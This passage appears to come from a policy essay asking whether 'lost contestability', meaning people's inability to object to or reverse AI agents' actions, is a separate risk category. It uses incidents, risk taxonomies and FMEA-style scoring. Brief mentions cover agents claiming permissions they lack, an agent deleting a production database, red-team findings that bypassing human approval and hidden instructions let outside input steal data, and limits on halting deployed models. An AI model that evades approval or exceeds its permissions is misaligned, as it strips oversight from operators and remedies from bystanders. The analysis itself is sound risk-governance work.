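Suppose the housing association tells its agent to rank suppliers by the share of appointments they keep. The agent has accurate records and calculates the shares correctly. The roofer has missed three appointments out of twenty, so she drops from second to ninth. But on all three days she came to the building and couldn't get in because the association had given her the wrong key. A manager who heard this would have put her back in second place. Nobody misused the agent and it didn't malfunction, but she loses work that a timely objection would have saved.

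Even if the association fixed the instruction by telling the agent to count only the appointments that suppliers missed through their own fault, the agent would need to know whose fault each one was, and the roofer is the person who knows about the key. Any rule short enough to write down leaves out some circumstances, and organisations often learn about them from the people who object.

So misuse and robustness failure don't cover every case, but that doesn't show that lost contestability is the missing category. The problem in Robodebt might be better described as bad rules, and perhaps the same is true of the roofer's ranking.

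### The case for a separate category

An advocate of a separate category could first point out that better agents may not reduce the number of people who need to object. Suppose an operator's agents take 10,000 consequential actions a day and get 1% of them wrong, which is 100 wrong actions. A better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, so the operator gives the agents ten times as much to do. They still take 100 wrong actions a day, now scattered among 100,000.

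People may also check a reliable system less carefully. One of the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied was the death of a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot system regularly for months. Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes of his last trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings. The researchers count a long run without trouble as one of the safeguards that people wrongly rely on. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen 999 correct cancellations in a row may not check the next one carefully enough to notice that it is wrong.

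The remedies differ as well. Training an agent to ignore instructions hidden in web pages does not ensure that a passenger is told he has lost his seat. Wang and colleagues make a related point about safety tests for agents, which typically fix what the user does and score how the model behaves. What the user is told about an action, when she can stop it and whether anyone can undo it depend on how the operator set up the agent. The same model could therefore pass the same test at two companies even if users could easily challenge its actions at only one.

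They also used this kind of difference when developing their list of twelve failures. They separated cases in which nobody had time to step in from cases in which someone tried to and failed, because the people involved could have done different things in each case. That division is sensible if the aim is to prevent the next failure. But a different remedy isn't enough to show a different risk, since seat belts and brakes work in different ways and both are there because of car crashes.

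The clearest argument for treating lost contestability as a separate category of risk concerns people who would have lost anyway. Suppose the roofer did miss three appointments through carelessness and deserves ninth place. Many people would say the association still wrongs her if it never lets her answer, because it has judged her conduct and treated her side of the story as irrelevant. Similarly, courts sometimes set aside a public body's decision because the person affected had no hearing, even though the body may make the same decision again. On this view, losing the chance to object is a harm in itself, even when every decision is correct.

 

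Nobody thinks an organisation owes a hearing to every sender whose email its spam filter blocks, so whether losing contestability wrongs someone must depend on the stakes and on what the organisation owes that person. Lyons and colleagues found that their Australian respondents disagreed about whether contestability is valuable in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability. Those who see it only as a means will think that a roofer whose ranking was correct has lost very little by being unable to contest it.

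### The case for a property that makes other failures worse

Engineers already have a way of handling something that causes no failures but makes them more dangerous. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways a product could fail and rate each one, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it would be, how likely it is and how hard it would be to detect. A common version multiplies the ratings:

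*risk priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection.*

Suppose a crack in a brake hose rates 9 for severity and 2 for likelihood. The score is 36 if the crack is easy to see and rates 2 for detection, and 144 if it is hidden and rates 8. Poor detectability quadruples the score, but it isn't a separate way for the hose to fail.

Difficulty of challenge could work in much the same way. Deleting the wrong database might rate 8 for severity and 3 for likelihood. Difficulty of challenge might rate 2 with Railway's 48-hour delay, for a score of 48, and 9 without the delay, for a score of 216. The ratings are invented, but they fit what happened at PocketOS, where the same mistaken command would have done far less damage on Railway's website than it did through the API.

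Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* began with this kind of analysis. Its later *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends stricter approval requirements the harder an action is to reverse and the further its damage could spread.

The comparison with engineering fails in two ways. In engineering, detection usually means catching a fault before the product reaches a customer, while most challenges begin after the agent has acted. The formula also cannot account for a correct decision made without a hearing, because there is no failure to rate. If the careless roofer was wronged, the formula is incomplete.

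### What the twelve failures show

Wang and colleagues found all twelve of their failure types at both low and high autonomy. They conclude that greater autonomy more often changed the form of a failure than its category. The 23 relevant incidents that their search had missed also fitted existing types. If giving agents more work had created a new kind of risk, one might expect at least some incidents to fit none of the types.

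The researchers built the list mostly from low-autonomy incidents, and they accept that a collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different divisions. They also say a new type would likely be needed for cases where agents act for people with conflicting interests, which none of their incidents involved.

A simpler answer is that the list already includes a lack of time to intervene and a lack of effective repair, so incidents in which people couldn't contest an action could be classified under those. The finding and Robodebt both suggest that AI agents didn't create the problem, but a risk doesn't have to be new to be a separate category.

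The Amazon listings show that a list of risks can include an incident and still miss part of it. Wang and colleagues use them as an example of unclear provenance, since shoppers couldn't tell that no retailer had made or seen the listing. That covers the shoppers' problem but not the retailers'. The retailers knew where their own products came from, and complained that nobody had asked them.

### Where current classifications put it

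In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Lost contestability is not among the eight risks they list under those headings. They say that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm, but they classify this as a reliability problem, which is a kind of malfunction. They discuss harm to third parties mainly in relation to markets, where companies may invest too little in safety because the harm falls on other people.

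Bengio and colleagues chose to cover only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader concerns, such as fairness and accountability, to other assessments, so they weren't judging contestability to be unimportant. They also used evidence published before December 2025, and most of the agent incidents described here happened after that.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader, with 1,725 risks taken from 74 earlier frameworks (Slattery, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). It sorts them by area of harm and by cause, recording whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

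The PocketOS deletion, if sorted by cause, would count as unintentional, caused by an AI system and arising after deployment. But people at Railway had decided, long before the agent was involved, to let deletions through the API run without a delay. Recording only the deletion would miss that decision, and recording both would produce two entries with different causes. This gives some reason to treat lost contestability as a separate category, at least when the aim is to find out who could have prevented the harm.

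Among the repository's narrower headings, governance failure and lack of transparency seem the closest fits. Both are among the five headings that the most documents cover in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, although a language model did the rating. If lost contestability belongs under governance failure, many documents already cover its category, but a document can discuss governance at length without giving the roofer anyone to contact.

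Microsoft added seven failures to its list in 2026, including compromised plug-ins, hidden instructions in images and agents that claim permissions they don't have. All seven are attacks on an agent or disclosures that help an attacker. The list was written for security teams, and none of the additions concerns a bystander who wants an action undone. Microsoft's tests, however, suggest why bystanders might need a remedy. During a year of trying to break into agent systems, its testers found that bypassing human approval was the weakness they could exploit most consistently. In some tests, an outside input led to stolen data without anyone doing anything after starting the agent.

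*Regulating AI Agents* comes closer to treating lost contestability as a separate category, because it lists oversight as its own challenge alongside performance, misuse, privacy and equity. But the oversight it examines is mostly the duty of the companies that supply AI systems and models, and a company can supervise its agent closely without considering objections from people outside the company.

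### Whether an existing category is enough

Lost contestability fits poorly under "loss of control", a term Bengio and colleagues use for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems couldn't yet cause this. Australian officials could have switched off Robodebt's averaging at any time during its four years, and Railway was able to restore PocketOS's data throughout the weekend. In both cases someone was in control, but the people affected couldn't get them to act.

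The category of systemic risk covers part of the problem. Bengio and colleagues define it as risk from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. If thousands of companies run agents and none hires enough reviewers, the resulting backlog would be systemic in that sense. One gym member's lost place in a class would not be systemic, even though the member was just as unable to object.

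If lost contestability belongs to an existing category of risk, accountability is the most plausible one. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe a condition in which AI systems' capacity for consequential action outpaces the means of assigning responsibility and remedying harm. They give three causes: many parties contribute to an outcome, agents act faster than people can intercept them, and legal and ethical norms have gaps. They don't discuss whether lost contestability is a separate category, but their account could cover most of it, including the problem of speed.

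Medsker and Virmani's example of successful accountability shows the kind of contestability that might be lost. Jake Moffatt relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot, and the airline refused to honour it. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded him C$812. Medsker and Virmani think he succeeded because the harm was discrete, the victim was identifiable, the cause was simple and a competent tribunal was available.

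None of those conditions concerns time. That didn't matter for Moffatt because he wanted money, and the money was still useful when it came. But the man whose seat an agent cancelled could meet all four conditions and hold the airline to account by winning his case a month after the plane left, and he would still have missed his flight.

A defender of the accountability category could answer that a proper remedy must be timely. Medsker and Virmani want people to have time to evaluate an agent's proposed action before it runs. They also want affected parties to have recourse after the action, through access to incident logs, a designated person who is legally responsible, and a specialised body to judge disputes. If accountability includes deadlines and a duty to preserve what a reversal needs, a separate category adds little. In practice, however, an operator may find it easier to name a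 responsible person, budget for compensation, and consider the matter closed.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a list of risks should cover only causes of harm or everything to check before letting an agent act. In most of the cases here, lost contestability seems to belong on the second list but not the first, because it doesn't make agents do harm, as misuse can. A blocked fire exit is similar. It doesn't start fires, but a safety inspector checks for it separately because an inspection for causes alone would miss it.

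### Whether it could contribute to a catastrophe

Perez argues that existing legal institutions are weakest against small harms that someone has to interrupt before they add up, and against catastrophes that unfold too quickly for courts or agencies to gather the evidence they need to make a decision. He takes his finding that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of incidents as support, but that figure doesn't show that speed was the reason. Where a stop was possible and the harm was informational, economic or societal, he found that legal or institutional authority was mostly what was missing.

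In the fast version, an agent that helps run a power grid might disconnect the wrong lines during a heatwave, and people might die before engineers could restore the supply. No objection could arrive in time, and a right to object afterwards would not bring anyone back. Governments can move quickly by their own standards, but not quickly enough to stop an action that takes nine seconds. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 came three days after one of the two models became public.

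It also isn't always clear who would order a stop. Perez notes that a US executive order on advanced AI, issued a week before the order to Anthropic, doesn't specify who may halt a system already in use. He also finds that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model already running. Even a fast and well-authorised stop can do damage. Abruptly shutting down a chemical plant, for example, can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent, so operators have to follow a sequence.

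Objections to a single irreversible act are useful only beforehand, when people can still dispute whether an agent should have that power at all. Residents can object to a chemical plant before anyone builds it, and they could have a similar say over an agent that runs their electricity. It is reasonable to demand that say, but the categories of robustness failure and loss of control already describe the danger quite well, and contestability mainly adds a claim about who should have been consulted.

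The slow version depends more directly on people's ability to object. Suppose agents across an industry make 100 wrong decisions a day. If people get 10% of the uncorrected errors fixed each day, the number of uncorrected errors levels off at about 1,000, because corrections then match new errors. If they get only 1% fixed each day, the number climbs towards 10,000. If nobody can contest anything, it reaches 36,500 after a year and keeps growing.

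One mistake can also spread widely before anyone objects. Wang and colleagues describe a software-building agent from Lovable that wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 users' records.

Accumulated errors would threaten a whole society only if they caused further errors or pushed in the same direction. Ten thousand wrongly ranked roofers would be a serious injustice, but the economy would carry on. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) warned of systemic and long-range effects, often on marginalised people, but it anticipated these harms and didn't measure them. Bengio and colleagues discuss the related possibility that losses of individual autonomy could build up across economic, political and social systems until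 they cross some threshold. They call this highly speculative and say that nobody has good methods for detecting or measuring it.

The better argument for a link is that an institution often learns a rule is wrong because many people complain about its results. If the people affected never hear of the decisions or can't reach anyone, the institution loses an early warning and may extend the same rule to more important matters. Robodebt partly supports this, since the low number of appeals helped to hide the scale of the problem. It also shows that a warning isn't enough, because the department received hundreds of rulings that cast doubt on averaging and kept using it.

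Robodebt is probably the closest example of small uncorrected errors accumulating into a disaster. The flash crash is the closest example of automated actions happening faster than institutions could respond. Neither case involved AI agents, and share prices largely recovered soon after the crash. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Perez tracked whether uncorrected errors combined into larger failures. Operators could begin to fill that gap by publishing a monthly count of their agents' known but uncorrected errors.
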